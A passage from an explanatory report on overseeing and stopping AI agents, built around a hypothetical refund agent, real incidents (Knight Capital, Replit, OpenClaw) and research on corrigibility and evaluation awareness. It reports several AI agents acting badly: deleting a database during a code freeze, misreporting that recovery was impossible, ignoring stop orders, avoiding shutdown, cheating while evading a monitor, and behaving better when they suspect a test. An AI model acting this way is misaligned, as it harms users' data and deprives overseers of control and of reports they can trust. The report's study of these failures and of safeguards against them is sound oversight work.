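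Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. At the hearing, Waymo said that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic. The first reason justifies finishing trips already under way, but not accepting new ones. The second is stronger, but a company that cannot tell how long an emergency will last has a reason to reduce its exposure early.

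Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both think operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman wants regulators to make a company that mishandled a blackout prove it can handle an earthquake.

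The case for linking permits to fleet size seems strong. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but a larger fleet sends more requests when the power fails. Backup staff would cost more, since most of them would be idle on most days. A company can also prepare by reducing the number of agents at work before they all need help.

Waymo seems to have done so in a storm on 18 November 2026. It tracked the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. A storm also gives more warning than a substation fire, so the episode is only modest evidence that Waymo would now act quickly in another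 blackout.

California has set its own deadline, requiring autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

### Asking too often and too rarely

Waymo designed its cars to ask for help even in some situations where they could confidently proceed. The company told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies. Asking this often does little harm when assistants are available, but when they are busy, a question the car could have settled itself delays one that needs a person. Frequent questions also tire the people who answer them.

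Asking too rarely is harder to notice, because an agent that wrongly pays a refund without asking leaves no unanswered request. The retailer finds out only if an auditor catches the error or the customer reports it, and few customers report a refund they weren't owed.

Records of past escalations can help to set the threshold. Suppose the refund agent attaches a confidence score to each request, and the retailer looks back at 1,000 requests for refunds averaging $40. Each one cost about $2 in clerks' time and customers' waiting. The numbers are invented:

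| Agent's confidence | Requests | Refunds the clerk refused | Loss prevented per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 30 | $12.00 |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 24 | $3.20 |
| Above 90% | 600 | 6 | $0.40 |

Asking is worth its $2 cost in the first two rows but not in the last. If the agent stopped asking when its confidence was above 90%, the retailer would save $1,200 in review and lose $240 in bad refunds. If refunds averaged $400, the same 1% error rate would make each question worth $4, so the agent should keep asking. The threshold therefore has to depend on the cost of a mistake as well as its likelihood. It should also rise when the clerks are busy, within the limits Wang and Rachev set for compulsory cases.

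The calculation assumes that every refusal is correct, and somebody should check that assumption. In its reply to Markey, Tesla says that senior staff audit a random sample of past help requests to see whether the operator took the right action. The retailer could do the same and compare the results with its seeded-error tests. If the clerks miss half of the bad refunds, asking them prevents only the other half, so better review would make more questions worth asking.

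Once the agent stops asking about a group of cases, the records on those cases also stop. The retailer could keep sending the clerks a random tenth of the high-confidence refunds, or 60 of the 600. If a new kind of fraud raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the sample would contain about six bad refunds instead of the usual one or none.

The retailer can learn little from past records about an event that has not happened yet. San Francisco's agencies want companies to test their emergency plans in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined disaster, and on the road if a city asks. The retailer could replay a day's complaints in a test system with the order database switched off, so that every copy of the agent asks for help at once. It would learn how quickly the queue grows, whether anyone notices, and what the agents do when neither the clerks nor the supervisor answers.

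## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Even when its clerks respond to every alarm, a retailer can lose money if its refund agent keeps paying after a clerk has tried to stop it. Stopping an agent can mean pausing its task, withdrawing its permissions or shutting it down. Recovering the money is a separate task and is sometimes impossible.

### What each intervention leaves running

When a clerk pauses a task, the agent stops between steps. It keeps its working notes and permissions, so somebody can inspect what it was about to do and let it continue if the alarm was false. Everything outside that task carries on, including the agent's other copies and any refunds already waiting in the payment system.

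The agent keeps running after it loses permission to use the payment tool. It may go on answering customers, and might offer store credit if it can't refund a card. Reid and colleagues warn that a change of permissions must interrupt agents that are already working, and they want an authorisation check at every privileged action. If the payment system checked permissions only when a case opened, an agent with 30 open cases could still issue refunds on all of them after losing permission.

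Shutting down an agent ends its program and may leave a job half done, such as an order cancelled without the customer being refunded. The agent's working notes are lost unless other software has saved them. Its login may remain valid, which would let any other program that uses it keep acting.

Rollback restores a system to its state before the agent acted but does not stop the agent, which may repeat the action on the restored records. A clerk who sees an agent issuing wrong refunds should therefore probably withdraw its payment permission first, because that stops the loss even if the agent ignores messages. Pausing the agent next preserves the evidence, and repairs can wait until the damage has stopped.

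### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

The refund agent may have launched five sub-agents to work through a backlog of complaints. Each is a separate program, so it may keep paying refunds while the manager's screen shows that the refund agent is off.

Reid and colleagues recommend that when someone stops a parent agent, it signals its sub-agents to stop, and they signal theirs. A parent that has crashed can't send this signal, so the software that runs the agents should also be able to send it, using its register of sub-agents.

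Time limits work even if the stop signal fails. For example, a sub-agent might expire after 15 minutes unless its parent renews it. Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on the number of sub-agents and on how fast they can use outside services. Together, these measures limit the possible damage. Five orphaned sub-agents that can each pay two $50 refunds a minute could pay out at most 5 × 2 × 15 × $50 = $7,500 before they expired. A five-minute limit would reduce the maximum to $2,500, but it would interrupt some legitimate work if a renewal arrived late.

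### Making actions reversible

Whether the retailer can undo an action depends largely on what it arranged beforehand:

| Action | Preparation | What the retailer still can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a program | The agent edits a copy, and a separate check releases it | Harm done after release |
| Deleting a customer's account | The system hides the account for 30 days before erasing it | Deletions that nobody questions within 30 days |
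| Editing order records | Hourly backups under a login the agent doesn't have | Up to an hour of genuine orders |
| Paying a refund | The payment system holds the money for an hour | Payments after the hour |
| Emailing a customer | The mail system holds the message for ten minutes | Anything the recipient has read |

The first row describes a staged change, in which the agent prepares the work somewhere harmless. The separate login in the third row matters because an agent that can delete both the records and their backups can make the loss permanent. Restoring a backup also erases any legitimate work people did after it was made. If the log shows exactly which records the agent changed, the retailer can repair only those.

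Payments and disclosures are hard to undo because they leave the retailer's own systems. Reid and colleagues point out that once an action has crossed into another organisation, the first organisation can't reverse it alone. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which are much slower than an agent. The retailer can ask a customer to return $50 or to delete an email containing another customer's address, but it can't make them forget the address.

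A delay gives the retailer a chance to stop a refund before it becomes irreversible. At present, its payment system sends each refund as soon as the agent requests it, and the retailer can't take the money back from the customer's card. Suppose the system instead holds every refund for an hour, during which any clerk can cancel it. The customer who wants $500 asks for ten $50 refunds, one every two minutes from 2:00 pm. The sixth request sets off an alert at 2:10, and a clerk responds by cancelling all ten at 2:45. The first payment would have gone out at 3:00, so the retailer loses nothing. Without the hold, it would have lost the full $500 by 2:18. A half-hour hold would have saved only $100, because eight of the ten payments would have gone out by 2:44.

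The hold gives a person time to check the payment before it is made, since it still can't be reversed afterwards. The hold must therefore last longer than it takes to notice an error, decide what to do and cancel. A one-hour hold won't help with a refund requested at 9 pm if nobody reads the alerts until morning, so the retailer might count only working hours. Honest customers wait a little longer, which matters less for a refund than it would for an emergency payment.

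The hold also limits losses when the retailer is slow to respond. If the agent requested $8,000 of bad refunds an hour and the retailer took 90 minutes to freeze payments, the retailer would lose $12,000 without the hold and $4,000 with it. But the clerk has to freeze the payment queue as well as stop the agent. Otherwise the payment system will keep paying refunds for an hour after the agent has shut down.

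### Knight Capital, 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, involved conventional software, not an AI agent. It is still instructive because software that follows fixed rules ought to be easier to stop than an agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the failure in detail and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

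Knight used an automatic router, SMARS, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after customers' orders were complete.

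In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's senior staff quickly noticed that something was wrong, because they saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. They could have known even earlier. Between 8:01 am and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

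Stopping the router took most of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight could eventually repair its software, but it had already traded with other parties and had to bear the loss. The most important missing safeguard was an automatic stop. The account in which the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. The SEC also thought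 a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Replit, 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software entrepreneurs, was building with it. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

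The deletion had finished before Lemkin could interrupt it. How long he took to notice is less clear. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes him returning to the project and finding the database erased. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a thread in which Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the deletion had happened at the end of the previous day.

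When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In an 18 July post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", so he seems to have had his data back within about a day of losing it. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may refer to the same rollback, since he had to start it himself.

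Replit already had a working rollback function, and its quick-start guide, as The Stack noted, said that it covered database changes. Lemkin lost time because he believed what the agent told him about what was possible. A deployer should write its recovery instructions before an incident and keep them where staff can read them without asking the agent. According to the guide, a rollback also discards the agent's conversation and every change made after the restore point. Anyone who wants to know why an agent deleted a database should therefore save a copy of the conversation before restoring the data.

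There was also no barrier between the app under development and the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun automatically separating the development and live databases. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes because it prevents the damage even if the agent ignores a freeze.

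### OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's context filled up and the software compressed the earlier text (called compaction). Yue says her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the logs that could confirm it.

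In the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she stopped the agent by killing its processes. This was more than three minutes after her first question. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy. Yue may have been able to restore many of them, because one of the agent's commands was to "trash" old messages and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Her published posts about the incident don't confirm whether she could.

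OpenClaw has a stop command. According to a reply to Yue quoted by PC Gamer, the single word "stop" aborts the current task, and a user with several tasks queued has to repeat it. Yue had sent longer sentences containing the word. Disconnecting the phone might not have helped either, because a session can continue after the user's device disconnects, according to OpenClaw's documentation as cited in CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*.

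A single rehearsal from her phone would have taught Yue the right command, or shown that it failed, while nothing was at risk. She also needed a way to stop the agent without messaging it. If she had set up a way to revoke its access to her mail account from her phone, she could have ended the deletions whether or not the agent complied. The test inbox gave false reassurance because it was too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not show whether the instruction to wait would survive it.

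### Whether kill switches and rollbacks suit agents

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that a person can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These obligations begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this will always be feasible for agents. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, but agents often operate in situations that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist if the agent has done something irreversible.

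Knight's failure supports the point about rollbacks, because its technicians went back to an older version of the software that turned out to be the dangerous one. An agent that has sent thousands of emails and changed records in several systems would be even harder to return to a known state.

The same failure suggests a partial answer on kill switches. Nobody at Knight had foreseen that Power Peg would start running again, but an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would still have worked, because it would have depended only on the size of the problem. Similarly, the retailer could block all refunds whenever the hourly total reaches three times its normal level, without first finding out whether the cause is fraud, a bad update or an obsolete returns policy.

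A limit of this kind cannot detect harm that doesn't change a total, such as a message that tells one customer where another lives. The objection seems right for irreversible actions with no number to monitor, and the retailer should not count on stopping the agent in time. It would do better to keep customers' addresses out of the agent's reach, or have a person approve any message that contains one. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using an agent. That is a fair objection to approving every message, but a weaker one to a spending limit, which adds almost no work until it trips.

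### What takes over when the agent stops

When the limit trips, customers will still be complaining about broken lamps. If nobody else can deal with them, the manager has a strong reason to leave an agent that is behaving suspiciously running a little longer. The SEC's order does not explain why Knight kept SMARS connected, but the router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and few technicians would readily disconnect such a system without instructions. A fallback service makes it less disruptive to stop an agent on a suspicion that may prove wrong.

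The retailer's obvious fallback is its clerks. In the earlier example, four clerks working by hand could settle 40 of the 50 complaints that arrived each hour. The other ten would join a queue, which would reach 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The retailer can plan for that by telling customers that some replies will take until the next day and having the clerks start with urgent cases. If it had cut its staff to two clerks when it introduced the agent, the queue would grow by 30 an hour, and the manager would be under pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone understood the fault.

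To work without the agent, the clerks also need logins that still function when the agent's permissions are gone, a current copy of the returns policy, and enough recent practice to apply it. A second AI agent would be a weaker fallback if it used the same model and faulty instructions. The retailer might do better with a plain web form that records complaints and makes no payments.

### Rehearsing the stop and timing it

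A drill should measure three periods. The time to notice runs from the first harmful action until someone raises the alarm. The time to stop runs from the alarm to the last harmful action, including any by sub-agents or left in a queue. The time to restore runs from that last action until the records are correct and customers have normal service again. The times should come from the payment system's log, because an agent may report that it has shut down while its sub-agents are still running.

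For a realistic drill, the retailer could run a copy of the refund agent with several sub-agents in a test system, have it start paying invented customers, and leave the staff on duty to deal with it. The retailer should hold some drills at night, some when the usual manager is away, and at least one in which the staff have only a phone. Reid and colleagues also recommend injecting faults such as delayed responses, corrupted outputs and unavailable sub-agents, to see whether the whole system contains the problem or makes it worse. It would also be good to test what happens when a sub-agent never receives the shutdown signal.

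The slowest result deserves the most attention. Suppose noticing a problem takes 25 minutes and five drills give stopping times of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 41 minutes, the last because the only person with the password was on a flight. The median stopping time is 4 minutes. Including the time to notice, the first four cases take at most 31 minutes, so the one-hour hold on refunds would cover them, but the fifth takes 66 minutes and would outlast it. Giving a second person the password would help more than making the usual stop a minute faster.

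Restoring data needs its own drill, because an untested backup may be incomplete. The retailer can load a backup into a separate system, compare it with the live records, and note how long this took and which orders were missing. It should also practise reversing a few test refunds through the bank, since this depends on another company.

Drills can cause damage too. In October 2011, ten months before its disastrous trading failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with invented data. According to the SEC, one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved, but did not review whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A drill should therefore end with somebody confirming that the test data has gone and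 the real permissions are back. If the drill exposes a weakness in one agent, the retailer should look for the same weakness in the others.

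## Whether the agent accepts correction

The retailer's payment system can block a refund whatever the agent does. But many corrections are instructions, such as "stop refunding lamps without a photograph", and those work only if the agent follows them. Theorists have worked out when an ideal agent would have reason to let a person correct it. One of their results implies that the worse the retailer's clerks are at judging requests, the less reason such an agent has to ask them. The evidence on today's language models is harder to interpret, partly because the models often identify their situation as a possible test.

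### The off-switch game

The agents that Soares and colleagues analysed were sure of their goals, so they had nothing to learn from a person's objection. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the agent can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to object, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

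Suppose the refund agent is considering a refund that is worth +10 to the retailer if the customer's claim is genuine and −10 if it isn't. The agent thinks the claim is genuine with probability 0.6. Switching off is worth 0, and the other options are worth:

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

asking a perfect overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 points by asking, because the overseer blocks every bad refund and approves every good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfect overseer is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Free information never hurts a rational decision-maker for the same reason.

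Asking helps only if the answer depends on whether the action is good. A power cut also switches the agent off, but it gives no information about the refund. Approval from a clerk who approves everything without reading it gives none either, so asking that clerk is worth 2, the same as acting without asking.

### How weak oversight reduces the incentive to ask

Now suppose the overseer is right with probability q, whether the claim is genuine or not. Asking is then worth

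0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 4

This exceeds the 2 points for acting only if q is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent that leans towards acting should ask only if the overseer is right more often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 95% sure of its refunds should ask only if its overseer is right more than 95% of the time.

That may be reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But an overconfident agent would also stop a competent clerk from switching it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, for several models of human error, that an agent with an imperfect overseer will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the overseer's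 preferences.

Real reviewers may be better at approving good actions than at blocking bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model by allowing a different error rate for each. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an overseer blocked bad refunds at that rate and approved every good one, asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.864 × (−10), or about 2.54.

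| Overseer | Value of asking | Gain over acting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Blocks 75% of bad refunds and no good ones | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Blocks 13.6% of bad refunds and no good ones | 2.54 | 0.54 |
| Approves everything | 2.00 | 0 |
| Blocks 13.6% of bad refunds and 10% of good ones | 1.94 | −0.06 |

As long as the overseer approves every good refund, the gain from asking is 4 points multiplied by the catch rate. If the delay from each request reduced the agent's score by one point, the agent would still ask a perfect overseer, but it would act without asking if the overseer caught fewer than 25% of bad refunds. Improving the clerks' catch rate would therefore help the retailer in two ways, by stopping more bad refunds and by giving an agent of this kind more reason to show the clerks its doubtful cases.

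A designer could instead make the agent less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the agent's incentive to ask, but an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. A refund agent that was unsure about every broken lamp would also fill the clerks' queue with claims to review.

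The original game assumes that the person knows how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent has seen a courier's photograph of the broken lamp, but the clerk can't open it and sensibly refuses large refunds without proof. The agent expects 0 points from asking and 10 from paying, so it pays without asking. Showing the clerk the photograph would solve this case, but the paper also finds that limited communication between the two can sometimes make the agent defer less, so giving clerks better information doesn't guarantee a stronger incentive to defer.

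### What the game leaves out

The game describes an ideal agent that calculates expected values correctly and wants what is best for the person. It is not evidence about language models. A language model may ask for approval because its instructions or training tell it to, and may keep asking even if the clerk never reads the requests. It may also act without asking, for reasons unrelated to the clerk. So the retailer can't infer from the table that its agent will start bypassing tired reviewers.

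Training could conceivably produce a similar effect. If a developer rewards an agent for good results delivered quickly, and requests for approval take time but rarely change the result, training might favour agents that ask less often. The game makes this a reasonable worry, but researchers would have to measure it in real models.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered only a single decision in which the person was the agent's only source of information. They acknowledge that an agent with other ways to learn might want to delay its shutdown until it had used them. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to make sure an agent aims at what is best for people. Two later proposals try to make an agent accept correction without relying so heavily on the person's judgement.

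### Ranking deference above the task

In early 2026 Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposed building the agent's score from five separate parts. Each part has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that doing well on the task can never make up for failing to defer. The weights below are invented but satisfy Nayebi's conditions, provided that any irreversible step costs at least half a point for caution:

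| Part of the score | How the agent gains or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 100 |
| Access to the switch | Up to −1 for changing the chance that a shutdown order would work | 70 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
| Caution | Up to −1 for changing what anyone could still do afterwards | 50 |
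| Task | Between −10 and +10 for the work itself | 1 |

An agent that acts without asking loses 2 × 100 = 200 points for deference. It could gain at most 120 points for truthfulness, 50 for caution and 20 for the task, a total of 190. The agent therefore scores higher by waiting for the clerk, however profitable a refund looks. This holds even if the clerk makes many mistakes, because the points for deference don't depend on whether the clerk's answer is right.

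The retailer can still lose money even if the agent waits for permission every time. If only 40% of the proposed refunds are genuine and the clerk approves them all, the retailer loses an average of 2 points per refund. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that going ahead would be worse than stopping. Anthropic's testers were far less vigilant than that. The proof also assumes that shutting down does no harm on average.

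The design also assumes that somebody can turn deference, truthfulness and caution into reliable scores, and that the agent maximises their sum. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly or plans badly, Nayebi can still put an upper bound on the probability of failure, but the bound weakens as the errors grow and the task gets longer. Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

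### Removing the reward for resisting

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, takes nearly any goal and changes how the agent is rewarded for pursuing it. An "update" is any change to the agent's goal, including a shutdown order. The transformation first lets the agent refuse updates freely, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing them. It then scores each action by how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, even when the agent accepts them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

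Suppose a refund agent would earn 10 points for working through its cases undisturbed. If it accepts updates, there is a 50% chance that the manager will shut it down before it earns anything. It could prevent the shutdown order, but the effort would cost it 2 points. With a bonus of 1 point for accepting, the scores are:

| What the agent does | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
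| Works normally and refuses updates | 10 | 10 |
| Works normally and accepts updates | 5 | 11 |
| Prevents updates and would refuse them | 8 | 8 |
| Prevents updates but would accept them | 8 | 9 |

A simple ban on refusing would leave the agent choosing between 5 and 8 points, so the agent would prevent the shutdown order. Under the transformed score, it does best by working normally and accepting the order if one comes. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one. This works only if the agent cares just about the immediate score for each choice, since caring about future scores would again give it a reason to keep running.

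The incentive to accept correction no longer depends on the clerk's skill, or on the agent wanting what is best for people. But the method needs accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused updates, and a real system would have to learn to make them. Preventing an update must also have at least a small downside for the agent, and the original goal must not include its own preservation. Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, but only by assuming a known list of the actions that would create agents that can't be corrected.

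In two small simulated worlds, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended. Agents trained in other ways almost never did in the first world, but in the second, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well. Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models could pass their coding task only by cheating, and had been told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. The prompt nearly eliminated their attempts to avoid detection, but they still cheated about nine times in ten. An agent that accepts correction may therefore still behave badly until someone corrects it. Hudson did not test whether training the models on the transformed goal would work better than describing it.

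### Corrections that change very little

An agent can accept a correction in words and then carry on much as before. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposed framework for governing military AI agents, calls this "correction absorption". The agent fits the correction into its existing plan, and the new plan leads to nearly the same behaviour. Sahoo measures it with a ratio:

correction impact = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

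Suppose the refund agent pays 100 goodwill refunds a day to customers who aren't strictly entitled to them. The manager tells it to cut the number to 40, and it replies that it will. The next day it pays 88. The manager intended a reduction of 60 and got 12, so the correction impact is 12/60 = 0.2. The agent may not have intended to resist; it may have thought, for example, that the instruction covered only new complaints. But a manager who read the reply instead of the payment log would think the problem was solved.

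Sahoo suggests requiring a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before an agent goes into service. In the paper's invented example, a surveillance drone acknowledges an order to ignore a target but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The paper doesn't measure how often real agents acknowledge a correction without fully following it, so the thresholds are only a starting point.

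The retailer could measure the ratio fairly easily, with some care. Goodwill refunds might have fallen by 12 that day anyway because fewer customers complained. To check this, the manager could leave a few copies of the agent on the old instruction and compare them with the rest. The manager should also check the total value that the agent gives away, since it might pay fewer refunds but issue more store credit.

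Sahoo also recommends control probes, which are small corrections that look like routine commands. The deployer sends them from time to time to see whether the agent still responds. The retailer, for example, might change the order the agent handles complaints in. But an agent that follows trivial instructions might not follow one that interferes with its task, so some probes should interfere with the task, for instance by telling the agent to leave a case it is about to close.

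### Errors that are easy to correct but hard to see

A correction can't start until somebody notices the error. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) tested whether small language models give any internal sign of a mistake before they commit to it. In one puzzle, the model had to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken. The intended answer is 36. Ruddell then added a misleading definition of "step" that led to 48, and looked for a disturbance in the model's internal activity as it wrote its answer.

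Microsoft's Phi-3-mini showed a disturbance 57 tokens (words or parts of words) before it committed to the wrong answer. Generating that many tokens takes one or two seconds on ordinary hardware, which is enough time for software to block an action. Mistral-7B-Instruct and a small Llama model showed no such disturbance. Yet Mistral was easy to correct. With the best type of intervention, it gave the right answer every time it kept to the required format. Ruddell calls this combination "steer blind", because a correction would work but nobody can tell when to make it.

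The study is too small to show how common the problem is. Ruddell could test only three models for warning signs, none with more than 7 billion parameters, and did not test the leading models. Even in Phi-3, the warning sign appeared in only 34% of 50 runs when the model chose its words with some randomness, as language models often do. The puzzle's correct answer is debatable, since a model that accepts the user's definition of a step has some reason to answer 48. Ruddell sells assessments of this kind and has not published the full formula. Measuring the signal requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

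Even so, the distinction is useful. If the retailer tests its agent by pointing out mistakes and finds that the agent always fixes them, the retailer has learned nothing about the mistakes that nobody points out.

### How current models behave in tests

After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during AISI's tests, the institute recreated the test in simulation to find out why (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. A deployer therefore can't ask an agent whether it will respect a limit and rely on the answer.

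Later models seem to have improved. Anthropic reported that one kind of breach occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored from the next version, Mythos 5.1. These breaches served the user's task rather than an independent goal of the model's. That is reassuring about motive, but an agent that oversteps to finish a job can still do damage. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 breaches in a million responses.

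In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and a more widely available version, Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Findings about Mythos therefore matter to ordinary companies that use Fable. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 went beyond its limits about as rarely as Opus 5.5, another recent model, and far less often than Mythos 5.

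It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to real work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model usually considered that it might be in an alignment test.

Anthropic looked for signs that its models suspected a test, both in their internal activity and in what they wrote. cheema (2026) summarises the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator using tools that read internal activity found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result,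 since suspicion could make a choice better or worse.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Suppose a developer runs 100 tests and the agent oversteps its limits in two of them. The agent suspected a test in 90 of the runs and stayed within its limits in all of those, so both violations came from the other ten. Its violation rate is 2% overall but 20% when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in only one in ten real tasks, it would overstep its limits in 0.9 × 20% = 18% of them.

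A second agent might also overstep in two runs out of 100, but be equally likely to do so whether or not it suspected a test. Its rate at work would stay at about 2%. The overall result alone would not distinguish the two agents. Looking separately at the runs in which the agent did not suspect a test would help, but two violations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The agent may also have been less suspicious in those runs because the tasks were different. As models become more suspicious, testers have fewer such runs to learn from.

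A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A deployed agent might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes. A fair reading is that Mythos 5.2 probably respects limits better than Mythos 5, but that nobody can yet say by how much in ordinary use.

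### What a deployer can check

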